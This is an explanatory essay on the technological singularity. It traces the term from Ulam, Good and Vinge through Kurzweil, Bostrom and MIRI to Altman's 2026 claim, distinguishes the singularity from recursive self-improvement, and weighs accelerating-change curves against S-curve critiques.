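# The Technological Singularity in Public Discourse: History, Framings and How It Differs from Recursive Self-Improvement

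## What is the technological singularity?

The technological singularity is a supposed point or period in which technological change becomes too fast or too strange for people to foresee or steer. In most versions, machine intelligence drives the change. For decades the people who used the term, mainly mathematicians, novelists and futurists, placed it in the future. But in July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). Most of the researchers whom reporters asked disagreed. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* covers five people's answers, and only the author James Barrat agreed with Altman.

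The two sides were partly talking about different things. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) contrasts two pictures of the singularity. In the older one, popularized by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, machine intelligence overtakes humanity in an unmistakable break, after which nobody can predict progress. In Altman's, the transformation starts while people are still in control and daily life still seems normal. Someone with the older picture could agree with Altman on all the facts and still say the singularity isn't here yet.

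The word "singularity" has no single agreed meaning. A reply to Altman from the University of Sydney (2026) treated one definition as correct, the one that the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge published in 1993. That is a reasonable choice, since Vinge did more than anyone to attach the word to intelligent machines, but people use it much more loosely. Danaylov (2012), in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, collected sixteen definitions and left the seventeenth entry open for the reader's own. He concluded that people use the term to show, or to hide, their ignorance.

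### The terms around it

Five other terms turn up wherever people discuss the singularity, and writers often swap one for another.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people can do. Nobody has settled which work counts or how well the machine must do it. Live Science, in *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, reports one demanding standard, under which a machine would have to match or beat the best human experts on ten tasks that the psychologist Gary Marcus devised with the AI researcher Miles Brundage. The tasks include writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and making a Nobel-calibre discovery, so a machine could outdo most people at most things and still fail. AGI is not the same as the singularity. Shivam describes AGI as a milestone that could come first, and Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications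 systems at Cambridge, complained to Live Science of a "deliberate confusion" between the two.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known 1997 definition, which Danaylov quotes, includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, so a program that only excels at chess does not qualify. The definition does not specify what a superintelligence runs on or whether it has experiences, so someone can expect superintelligence without expecting a machine to "wake up".

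"Far exceeds" can be read in two ways. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, distinguished a mind like ours that only runs much faster, which he called weak superhumanity, from one that is better in kind. He doubted that a dog's mind, sped up until it had lived a thousand years, would arrive at a single human insight. He thought that most speculation about superintelligence pictured the faster mind, but that considering the second kind would give a better idea of the world after the singularity.

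Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a feedback loop in which AI systems help produce more capable AI systems, which then do the same work better. A feedback loop is any process whose output goes back in as input. For example, when someone holds a microphone too close to its loudspeaker, the microphone picks up the loudspeaker's sound, the amplifier makes it louder, and the microphone picks up the louder sound. Within a second, a howl fills the room. Feedback loops can have limits, and the howl stops getting louder when the amplifier reaches its maximum output.

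Exponential trends can also be easy to miss early on. *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), describes a lake whose lily pads double in number every few days. The owner watches for months and sees only small patches. He goes on holiday when the pads cover less than 1 percent of the water, and returns a few weeks later to find the whole lake covered and the fish dead. Seven doublings multiply the pads by 128, which is enough to fill the lake from a starting cover of a little under 1 percent.

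Neither example quite captures RSI, though. In recursive self-improvement, the thing that does the improving is supposed to get better at improving, whereas the hundredth generation of lily pads is no better at multiplying than the first. Toolmaking comes closer, since a workshop can use a lathe to cut the parts of a more accurate lathe, and then use that one to make a third. Crowcroft made the toolmaking comparison to Live Science to play RSI down. He said people have used tools to make better tools since the age of flint, and programmers have done it for as long as they have had compilers, the programs that turn human-readable code into instructions for a machine. He is right about that, but in all of his cases a person decides what to make next and judges whether it is any good. Writers differ on how much of that work the machine must take over before the loop counts as RSI. Axios, in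 *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), reserves "full" RSI for AI that repeatedly helps to build stronger successors with minimal human guidance, while Shivam's definition allows no human direction at all.

An intelligence explosion is a runaway loop in which intelligent machines design ever more intelligent machines until they far exceed human intelligence. The term comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who used it in 1965. Shivam credits Good with describing the singularity, but Danaylov points out that Good never used that word.

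Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A slow takeoff would last years or decades, and a fast one would take much less time. Vinge leaned towards a fast takeoff. He cited a story by the novelist Greg Bear in which the major changes happen in hours, and he wondered what the world would look like a month or two, or a day or two, after the event. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman leaned towards a slow takeoff. In Quiroz-Gutierrez's summary of the essay, AI keeps improving and each new ability becomes routine.

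### Where the word comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down. Kurzweil uses the example y = 1/x. When x is 0.1, y is 10, and when x is a millionth, y is a million. As x shrinks toward zero, y grows without limit. At zero, y is undefined because division by zero has no meaning.

Ximera, an online mathematics course from Ohio State University, also covers "removable" singularities, where the curve is smooth on both sides of a single missing point and the gap can be filled by supplying the value. The technological metaphor draws on the other kind, where the values grow without bound. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains that the function in the metaphor is the rate of progress. Taken literally, then, the word means a date at which the formula for technological progress has no value.

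Physicists borrowed the word to describe black holes. According to NASA's *Black Hole Anatomy*, general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, predicts a point at the centre of a black hole where matter reaches infinite density. Astronomers do not know whether such a point physically exists. The prediction may only mark the limit of the theory, where quantum effects that relativity leaves out become important. As in mathematics, the problem may lie in the equations. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* describes the shared idea as a graph that heads towards infinity and no longer gives useful results.

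The black hole's surface, called the event horizon, lies some distance out from the singularity at the centre. Anything inside the event horizon would have to travel faster than light to escape. Nothing can, so nothing that crosses the horizon comes back, and according to NASA, no information about what happens inside can reach an observer outside.

Popular writers mostly use "singularity" to mean something like a black hole's event horizon, which is difficult to see past from outside, rather than the singularity at its centre. When the writer Kevin Kelly objected that exponential growth is smooth and contains no special point, Kurzweil (2006) agreed in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, writing that the metaphor was "not to a point of infinity" but to the event horizon. He had already said in his book that the growth rates he expected would stay finite, so his Singularity, the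 best known, is not one in the mathematical sense. Kurzweil's *Epilogue* (2005) even estimates an upper limit on the universe's capacity to support intelligence, about 10^90 calculations per second, though he goes on to speculate that intelligence might spread into other universes and so escape any limit.

Vinge first used the image in the magazine *Omni* in 1983. Danaylov quotes him comparing the coming transition to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", rather than to the horizon. The centre interested Vinge because it is impenetrable, so he too meant that people cannot see in. Other writers confuse the centre with the horizon. *Is This the Singularity?*, a popular essay, calls a singularity the physical equivalent of dividing by zero, which describes the centre well, but then says that nobody can observe anything past the point where spacetime breaks down. The view is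 actually blocked at the horizon, where relativity still holds.

The event horizon image has been used to make several different claims, which matters more than the confusion about physics, since that does little harm. Vinge and Kurzweil used the black hole to claim that people cannot see what lies beyond the singularity. When Altman wrote in 2025 that "we are past the event horizon", he meant that the decisive moment had already passed, and Axios used the image in the same way in August 2026. Bostrom made a different point in remarks that The Week reports in *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. He said that a person who falls into a black hole may cross the horizon without noticing anything, but can never rejoin the rest of the universe afterwards. If that comparison is right, a lack of visible upheaval is not evidence that the singularity has yet to begin. But if the singularity makes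 every forecast impossible, or is an unmistakable break, then the fact that ordinary life continues as before is evidence against Altman's claim.

The comparison with a black hole is also imperfect, because a black hole hides its interior from observers who stay outside, and nobody can stay outside the future. People alive during a singularity would see what was happening around them, whether or not they understood it. The metaphor works only as a claim about forecasting, which Vinge made more strongly than Kurzweil. Vinge wrote of a point where "our models must be discarded". Kurzweil said only that seeing past the horizon was difficult, and he then wrote at length about what he expected beyond it.

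### An outcome and a mechanism

"Singularity" usually refers to an outcome or an era. Kurzweil defines it as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. Recursive self-improvement is one mechanism by which AI might get better, and one could look for it inside a single company without asking how anyone else's life had changed.

News reports on Altman's remark used "singularity" for both a mechanism and its outcome. ABC News described the mechanism, defining the singularity as the threshold at which the technology can improve itself, as did Axios, which called it the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. Live Science described the outcome, a turning point after which people can no longer predict or control where technology goes. To judge the remark by the first two definitions, a reader would want to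 know how much of OpenAI's research its own models were doing, and to judge it by the third, whether anyone could still make a sensible forecast.

The mechanism is easier to check than the era, at least in principle. Shivam goes further and says that a system either is or is not improving its successor on its own. This is too simple, because people disagree about how much human help the definition allows, but one can at least measure things such as who writes the code and who chooses the experiments. It is much less clear what one would measure to find out whether an era had begun.

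The singularity and recursive self-improvement could each in principle occur without the other. Vinge listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence, and only the first was a computer that is superhumanly intelligent on its own. The others were large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman, and biological improvements to the human brain. A singularity that came from biology would not require AI systems that build better AI systems.

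Recursive self-improvement can also happen without a singularity. Fortune (2025) described the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental coding program that modifies itself over many generations to find versions that score higher on programming tests. Over 80 generations, its score on SWE-Bench, a common test, rose from 20 percent to 50 percent, and many of the tricks it found still worked when the researchers swapped in a different language model. This self-improvement was limited and had no effect on how people lived. A much stronger loop might also take a long time to have visible effects outside the laboratory. Axios notes that even after a rapid intelligence explosion, companies would have to redesign the way they work, and employees would have to decide when to trust the new systems.

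## How did the idea reach the general public?

For its first twenty-five years, the idea stayed among specialists. The earliest known use of the word "singularity" for it is in one sentence of an obituary for John von Neumann, a mathematician who did founding work in game theory and computing and died in February 1957. His friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote the long obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), for the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*. Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating technology, which gave "the appearance of approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". Beyond it, he wrote, human affairs as people knew them could not continue.

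Ulam did not elaborate. His sentence follows von Neumann's remark that people might one day lose interest in abstract science, and the next paragraph is about von Neumann's jokes. Ulam does not mention intelligent machines or make clear which of the two men came up with the word "singularity". In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is a kind of singularity near which a function takes almost every possible value, but Ulam may have meant only that the break would be fundamental. When Vinge quoted the passage in 1993, he wrote that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity", which is more than Ulam had reported. Vinge did notice that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress, not superhuman intelligence. Popular histories still tend to credit von Neumann with the word.

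I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) brought machines into the idea, and it also began among specialists. In a note reprinted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, Good traced the paper to two talks, one in October 1962 at a conference on "biocommunications" at a Los Angeles neuropsychiatric institute and the other in January 1963 at a meeting of the IEEE, the electrical engineers' professional society. He opened the paper with a quotable sentence: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He then devoted about four of some fifty pages to such machines and their value. Most of the rest concerns information retrieval and how groups of brain cells might hold meanings and memories. Later writers often quote the passage on the intelligence explosion, which is a few lines long.

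### A column in *Omni*

Vinge took the idea to a much more mixed readership. He traces his own use of the word to a panel at an artificial intelligence conference in the early 1980s. He then wrote about the idea in an opinion column for the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, an American magazine of science and science fiction. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he lists the column as "my first in-print fling at the Singularity".

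*Omni* was an unusual place to publish a claim about humanity's future. Bob Guccione, who had made his fortune from the pornographic magazine *Penthouse*, launched it in 1978 with a budget that Kirkus Reviews' *Visionary Omni Magazine* puts at $5 million. The magazine spent the money on full-page colour art and good writers, whom it paid a dollar a word, according to Vice's *Omni the Forgotten History of the Best Science Magazine That Ever Was*. The historian McCray (2013), in *Making Scientific Americans*, describes its core readers as mostly single men aged 18 to 34 with money to spend. Advertisers offered them foreign cars, digital watches and expensive liquor. Ben Bova, a former editor, told McCray that the staff liked to imagine their reader as someone who read the Sunday *New York Times*.

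The magazine printed interviews with physicists such as Richard Feynman and Freeman Dyson alongside articles on UFOs, psychics and the Loch Ness Monster. Its short stories were often about the same technologies as its non-fiction. So general readers first encountered the singularity in a magazine that deliberately mixed reporting and speculation. That probably helped the idea find an audience, but it can't have helped persuade scientists to take it seriously.

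Vinge's column also raised a practical problem that Ulam and Good had not, which he faced himself as a science-fiction writer. He wrote that the singularity "already haunts a number of science-fiction writers" because it ruled out realistic stories about an interstellar future.

### The essay of 1993

Ten years later Vinge set out the argument at length for a very different audience, at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute held on 30 and 31 March 1993. NASA put the paper on its technical reports server. Vinge added a notice that let anyone copy, translate and distribute the whole article in any medium, so people could post it on the early web without a publisher's permission.

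That same year, Vinge's essay appeared in *Whole Earth Review*, a magazine of tools and ideas that had grown out of the counterculture. Stewart Brand, the founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, had invited Vinge to contribute to an issue he was guest-editing. Brand had learned of the singularity from one of Vinge's novels, and he wrote in his introduction that he could think of no other technical paper with so many references to science fiction.

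The *Whole Earth Review* version, Vinge (1993), *Technological Singularity*, is shorter than the NASA one and sounds more certain, with fewer reminders that Vinge is making an argument. At NASA, he wrote "I argue in this paper that we are on the edge of change". The magazine version drops "I argue in this paper that" and states the rest as fact. It also drops "I think" from "I think it's fair to call this event a singularity". Vinge also cut a passage in which he guessed that new ideas now reached the wider culture in about eighteen months, where they had once taken decades, and then admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age. Brand wrote that Vinge had revised the piece himself, so he may have made these changes only to tighten his prose for a magazine.

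By January 1995, Vinge was explaining the idea in *Wired*, then a new magazine about digital culture. Elon University keeps the passage in its archive of early predictions about the Internet.

The economist Robin Hanson thought people talked about the idea a great deal but rarely examined it. To change that, he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version, including Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, Dyson and several novelists (Hanson, 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Thirteen did, and Vinge replied. The discussion then moved to the Extropians email list for two weeks in September 1998, where anyone could join in. The list was a forum for people who hoped technology would let them live longer and think better.

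The debate showed that people were already using the word in different ways. In the collected *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998), Nick Bostrom separated three meanings: extremely fast progress, the arrival of superintelligence, and the impossibility of knowing what comes after. He asked whether, if the first two happened without the third, people should say that there had been no singularity or that Vinge had described it wrongly. Bostrom called the question purely verbal, but he wanted it settled so that people would stop misunderstanding one another. He also objected to making unpredictability part of the definition, because he thought it discouraged people from trying to work out what would follow.

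Hanson had hoped to hold the discussion together by tying it to the views of Vinge, the person most associated with the word "singularity", but this didn't work very well. *Re: Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1998) quotes a message in which Hanson complained that many participants preferred to discuss their own concept of the singularity. In a reply that Hanson forwarded to the list, Vinge observed that discussions of his writing had usually spread to "things quite different". Comments by eight of the participants reappeared fifteen years later as a book chapter, *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013), but by then the public was learning about the singularity from other people.

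### Science fiction as a carrier

If minds far beyond ours run the world, a novelist can't convincingly describe what they do, and a human reader couldn't follow it anyway. Vinge believed that writers of "hard" science fiction, which tries to respect real science, were the first to feel this problem. In the NASA essay he described it as "an opaque wall across the future". Writers who wanted to use the singularity had to find a way around the problem.

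In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), the novel that had caught Brand's attention, Vinge skipped the Singularity itself. A few people from the twenty-first century spend fifty million years in "stasis" fields, where time stands still, and emerge to find an Earth without people. Each has a theory about where everyone went, but Vinge never reveals which is right. Charles Stross, a British novelist, set *Singularity Sky* (2003) well after the event. In *Accelerando* (2005) he attempted something harder, following one family through it. According to SF Encyclopedia, the title conveys the dizzying sense that information technology is starting to speed out of control.

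Journalists also explained the singularity by retelling these novels. Popular Science's *Is Science Fiction About to Go Blind?* introduces the word through a scene from *Accelerando*, then still unpublished, in which a journalist joins three crew members in a copy of an old Amsterdam pub and asks whether they believe in the Singularity. The article then calls the term "very real" and credits it to Vinge. The American Interest's *Humanity 2.0* (2007), an essay in a magazine of politics and foreign affairs, also uses novels to explain the idea and calls *Accelerando* the quintessential one. It repeats a joke from Ken MacLeod's *The Cassini Division*, in which the singularity is "the rapture of the nerds".

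The meaning shifted slightly as the idea spread. In its review of *Singularity Sky*, the online science-fiction magazine Strange Horizons gave more than one definition, including the point where technological progress accelerates "to near infinity". Ordinary inventions would meet that definition if they came fast enough. Vinge had said that for him superhuman intelligence was the essence, and that without it there would only be a glut of technical riches.

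Fiction also gave the idea some of its lasting associations. Vinge and Stross wrote about uploaded minds, vanished populations and people who live more or less for ever. Many of their readers would have had these images in mind before they came across Good's short argument about machine design.

### Kurzweil and the mass press

Bostrom later described the idea's rise to popularity as "starting with Vernor Vinge's seminal essay and continuing with the writings of Ray Kurzweil". Unlike Vinge, Kurzweil was an inventor and entrepreneur, known for reading machines for blind people and for electronic keyboards. He had already written popular books about intelligent machines. The wider public came to associate the singularity with him, although the Australian writer Damien Broderick, one of Hanson's commentators, had published a popular book about it first. Broderick's *The Spike* (1997) renamed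 the event after the shape of its graph.

Kurzweil made his case in "The Law of Accelerating Returns", an essay he published on his website in 2001. He expanded it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and wrote a sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). Vinge, a novelist, had relied on analogies and was uneasy about the prospect. Kurzweil presented graphs, gave a single date (2045) and offered the prospect that people would merge with their machines and benefit. A website of Kurzweil's writings also carries Vinge's 1993 essay, retitled *What is the Singularity?*, with a note that introduces Vinge to readers who may know only Kurzweil.

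A date and a set of curves gave critics something definite to attack. In June 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the engineers' society that had heard Good speak in 1963, published a special report on the singularity. The idea was by then a popular movement, and the magazine asked experts for their verdict. Vinge wrote for the issue, and so did several sceptics. The psychologist Steven Pinker told the magazine there was "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity". Gordon Moore was also doubtful, even though singularity writers rely heavily on Moore's law, his observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular pace.

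The general press was less severe. In January 2011 the evening news programme of NPR, the American public radio network, broadcast "The Singularity: Humanity's Last Invention?", whose title borrows a phrase from Good. A month later *TIME* put the subject on its cover with the line "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". The article, by Lev Grossman, focused on Kurzweil.

That cover line is little like Vinge's prediction to NASA that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years and that "the human era will be ended" shortly after. *TIME* gave a later date and promised readers eternal life. Vinge's idea took twenty-eight years to get from *Omni* to the cover of *TIME*, so his guess about how fast ideas travel had not held for his own, either.

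### The institutions that took the name

By then several organisations had formed around the word. The oldest was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, had been on Hanson's list of invitees two years before. The founders set out to speed up the creation of smarter-than-human AI, but Yudkowsky changed his mind over the next few years, and the institute turned to working out how to make such an AI safe. To win people over to its cause, it also held a yearly public conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012.

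Singularity University, which Kurzweil co-founded in 2008, is a teaching business that says it uses "exponential technologies" to take on the world's biggest problems. Vinge gave a talk there in 2012. By then, the institute's main concern was a machine that designs its own successor, but a student could complete the university's courses on fast-improving technology without ever worrying about such a machine.

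The Singularity Institute and Singularity University sounded like one organisation to outsiders. In December 2012 the university bought the Singularity Summit, and the institute agreed to give up its name as part of the deal. On 30 January 2013 MIRI (2013) announced that it had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute "to avoid brand confusion" with the university.

The announcement gives separate reasons for choosing the new name. In the institute's market research, researchers in particular had said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". They also pointed out that an organisation's work can change, so a general name is safer, and the announcement lists university laboratories with bland names as examples. The new name also fitted a move towards technical research, which MIRI described as a shift away from "movement-building"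 when its new website opened a few weeks later. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* likewise dates a reduction in public outreach to 2013.

MIRI kept its mission, which was to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society, and the announcement does not criticize the idea of the singularity, so none of this amounts to a change of mind. The word "partisan" does suggest, though, that "singularity" had become a label that some researchers did not want on their CVs.

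The institute's supporters were blunter. LessWrong, a web forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, discussed the name change in a thread titled *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2013). One commenter reported that when he mentioned the Singularity Institute in the pub, people who knew the word said "ah, Kurzweil!" Another had told a colleague about the institute, and the colleague mentioned an episode of the television series *Fringe*. A third said that nearly everyone outside the two organisations' own circles, including almost every journalist, mixed them up. Someone else thought "singularity" sounded pseudoscientific. These few comments from sympathisers are not a representative sample, but the commenters had spent years explaining the name to strangers, and most were glad to see it go.

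### Why Bostrom dropped the word

Bostrom (2014) made the same break a year later in *Superintelligence*, the book that did most to bring the dangers of advanced AI to a wide readership. On the first page, he warns that the book is not about "the miscellaneous notions sometimes gathered under the rubric of 'the singularity'". Two pages later, he explains that people had used the term "confusedly in many disparate senses" and that it had picked up an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". Since most of those meanings had nothing to do with his argument, he preferred to do without the word.

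Bostrom had made the first complaint in Hanson's debate sixteen years earlier, and the word's popularity had made the problem worse. The second complaint was newer. By 2014 many readers associated the word with Kurzweil's hopeful future, but Bostrom was writing about how superintelligence might go badly wrong, so putting "singularity" on the cover would have raised the wrong expectations.

Bostrom also wanted to avoid relying on growth curves, as Kurzweil had, because a sceptic who distrusted the curves could dismiss everything that came with them. He did discuss the long history of economic growth, but he wrote that the case for taking machine superintelligence seriously "need not rely on curve-fitting exercises". So he kept Good's term, "intelligence explosion", and "superintelligence", and dropped the rest.

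Although Bostrom avoided the word "singularity", his book *Superintelligence* reached number 17 on the *New York Times* list of bestselling science books for August 2014, according to Wikipedia's article on the book. That same month, Elon Musk made headlines by agreeing that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Bostrom said in the interview *Letter from Utopia* that one of his aims had been to get more people to consider that AI, if it achieved its original ambition, would arguably be the most important event in human history.

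Bostrom's more precise terms prevented only some of the confusion. Columnists tried to rebut his book by listing things that AI systems of the time could not do, although he had acknowledged that highly intelligent machines might be decades away. People who worked on AI risk, however, adopted "superintelligence" and "intelligence explosion" as their usual terms, and "singularity" came to sound dated to them, like a word from Kurzweil's era. The word returned to the front pages in 2025 and 2026, when Altman and other heads of AI companies began to say that the singularity was close or had already started.

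## Which different claims do popular writers make about it?

Popular accounts of the singularity mix three independent claims. Yudkowsky (2007) separated them into three schools in a short essay, because he found it "very annoying" to see them mashed up into "Singularity paste". The accelerating-change school expects technology to keep speeding up, as it has for centuries. The event-horizon school expects minds greater than ours and a future too strange to foresee. The intelligence-explosion school expects such minds to design still greater ones in a runaway process. Yudkowsky gave each school a modest "core claim" and a bolder "strong claim", and observed that the core claims support each other while the strong claims tend to contradict each other.

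The core claims connect easily enough that they can sound like a single theory. If technology is speeding up, machines smarter than people will arrive sooner. Once they exist, they can work on their successors, and people will struggle to guess what they do next. But a reader who distrusts one claim may then reject the others too. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* recounts how its writer first met the idea in a Wikipedia article full of Kurzweil quotations and exponential graphs, and dismissed it, while still believing that AI was achievable and would have a profound effect on the world.

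Yudkowsky listed himself, with Good, as an advocate of the intelligence explosion, so he was not a neutral judge. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009), by a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was a broader survey and found nine meanings in the literature. Sandberg concluded that the major groupings were much the same as Yudkowsky's, and credited Bostrom with noticing them first, in the 1998 debate.

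Several of Sandberg's nine meanings don't fit the three schools, though. Some writers mean a change in how life is organised, comparable to the origin of multicellular organisms. Others mean a crisis that comes when society becomes too complex to stay stable. Still others mean the "inflexion point", when progress is at its fastest and starts to slow down, which is the reverse of what most readers would expect the word to predict. Yudkowsky knew of this last meaning but left it out because he considered it a definition with no argument attached.

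Sandberg also listed the arrival of superintelligence separately from the intelligence explosion, and he described a model in which the first happens without the second. In this model, machine intelligence rises at a steady pace from a very low start, and no machine improves itself. People pay little attention to differences between machines far less intelligent than they are, but they are very sensitive to differences near their own level. They therefore notice little progress for decades, and then the machines seem to overtake them suddenly.

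### Accelerating change

The core claim of this school is that people underestimate future change, because they expect about as much as they have seen in their own lifetimes, while each advance in technology speeds up later ones. The strong claim is that the change follows curves smooth enough for people to predict the dates of particular inventions.

Kurzweil is the best-known writer to make both claims. His "law of accelerating returns", set out in an essay of the same name (Kurzweil, 2001), starts with biology. Each stage of evolution produces more capable methods, which the next stage uses, so evolution speeds up. The first steps of life took billions of years. Later, new body plans appeared within tens of millions of years, and *Homo sapiens* within hundreds of thousands. Toolmaking then continued the acceleration at a speed that genes could not match. As a technology becomes more useful,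 people also invest more in it, which speeds up growth further.

The best evidence Kurzweil offers is a graph of 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century. It shows how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy with each machine, adjusted for inflation. The vertical scale is logarithmic, so equal steps multiply the value by equal amounts, and ordinary exponential growth would make a straight line. Kurzweil's points curve upwards instead. By his figures, speed for a given price doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

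He fits the points with a formula whose exponent itself grows exponentially. For $1,000, the formula gives about one calculation every 28 hours in 1900 and about 2.5 billion a second in 2000. To get a date for human-level hardware, he estimates the brain's capacity by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each, and by 200 calculations a second for each connection. The result is 20 million billion calculations a second, and he uses the curve to find when $1,000 will buy that many. The brain estimate is rough, but the curve is so steep that an error of a factor of 100 moves the date by only about six years.

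Kurzweil also has a small mathematical model of why the points should bend. Computing power, V, is proportional to W, which is what people know about building computers, and W grows at a rate proportional to V:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

Together these give plain exponential growth. He then adds N, the amount people spend on computing, and assumes that it grows exponentially by itself. Knowledge now grows at a rate proportional to N × V, so its percentage growth rate rises along with spending. (The solution he prints has time squared in the exponent, which is slower than his own equations imply. The formula he fits to the 49 machines doesn't have this slip.)

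Sandberg asks why spending on computers should grow independently of knowledge. More knowledge ought to make the economy richer, and a richer economy could spend more on computers. If the model included this link, it would reach infinity at a finite date. In a later discussion with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, Kurzweil tentatively ruled out growth that fast, largely because infinite information seemed unlikely. That is a sensible reason, but it comes from outside the model, and the support for the curve is its fit to the data.

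Kurzweil's other main curve has much weaker data behind it. He claims that the rate of "paradigm shifts", or fundamental changes of method, doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will see something like 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. The data depend on someone's judgement of what counts as a paradigm shift. Theodore Modis, a forecaster who studies growth curves, collected turning points from various sources and found that a curve that levels off fitted them best, with the present about halfway up. Kurzweil re-plotted the same data and got his doubling every decade. Sandberg, who describes both analyses, warns that people have more records of recent events and find them more dramatic, and that it is easy to pick the points that suit one's expectations. He mentions one equation for the dates of great shifts in human thought that rests on five data points.

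Kurzweil expects human intelligence to grow along with that of machines. He predicts that robots the size of blood cells will travel through the brain's capillaries and map it from inside, and that people will join their minds to the resulting technology. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes his claim that by 2045 we will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with what we have made. He expects most intelligence to be nonbiological by then, but still counts it as human because it grew out of human civilisation. He sees this as an expansion of humanity, while others see people losing control to machines. His picture is attractive but not very definite, and The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of* calls his Singularity "somewhat hard to pin down by design".

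### Do the curves level off?

Rabbits that reach a new country multiply exponentially until they run short of food and space. Their numbers then trace an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then flattens out near a limit. The simplest equation for this, which Sandberg applies to knowledge, is

dX/dt = r(K − X)X

where X is what people know, K is all there is to know, and r sets the pace. While X is small, K − X hardly changes, so the growth looks exponential. As X approaches K, growth dies away. The trouble for a forecaster is that the early part of an S-curve looks just like the early part of an exponential.

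Modis argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that every natural process that seems exponential turns out to be an S-curve. He calculates that only about tenfold growth remains after the "knee" where Kurzweil sees the explosion starting.

Kurzweil had already conceded part of this in 2001, when he wrote that any particular technology follows an S-curve and that Moore's law would end by 2019. But he counted the integrated circuits it describes as the fifth in a series of computing technologies, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and transistors. He argued that each new technology took over as the previous one reached its limits, so the S-curves together formed a continuing exponential. He expected three-dimensional chips to come next.

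Modis, who had studied chains of S-curves for years, replies in *There will be no singularity* (Modis, 2011) that one curve does not pick up exactly where the last one stopped. Growth is slow in between, while things "regroup and reorganize themselves". Kurzweil has the stronger argument for computing, because his graph runs through four changes of technology without an obvious long lull. But four changes are few, and the law doesn't guarantee that a sixth or seventh technology will be ready when engineers need it. The success of computing also doesn't show that cars or medicines will improve in the same way.

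The paradigm-shift curve is easier to attack. According to Modis (2012), the exponential version implies more milestones in 2025 than in the whole twentieth century. Hardly anyone would rank 2025 above the century that produced antibiotics, nuclear power and the computer. Modis predicted instead that the rate of change was about to decline, and that the baby-boom generation would see more change than anyone before or after them. Even if Kurzweil's count of milestones is wrong, those predictions don't follow, because AI could speed up change again.

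Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's objection was mainly about software, though people often group him with the S-curve critics. He and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published it in *MIT Technology Review* in 2011. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, the argument is that fast hardware is not enough for human-level AI. The software would have to come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from some way of duplicating brains, or from building something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought the science had barely begun, and he expected a "complexity brake", meaning that the limits of human understanding would slow the work.

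Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen had apparently not read the 2005 book whose title he was playing on, and had cited only the 2001 essay. Kurzweil had called copying the brain's design the "most compelling scenario" for getting the software. Allen was right that neuroscience would be slow, but developers have since built very capable AI by training large networks on text and other data, without first understanding the brain. The obstacle he described therefore applied mostly to the route Kurzweil favored, which developers didn't take.

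### The event horizon

As Yudkowsky states it, Vinge's core claim is that the future will differ in kind from the past if technology now produces minds greater than ours, because people have been the most intelligent creatures on Earth for about a hundred thousand years and human brains have produced all our technology. This claim doesn't depend on technological progress following a particular curve. The strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about the future after such minds exist.

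Vinge thought superhuman minds could come from AI, computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. Having four possible routes made him more confident that one would work.

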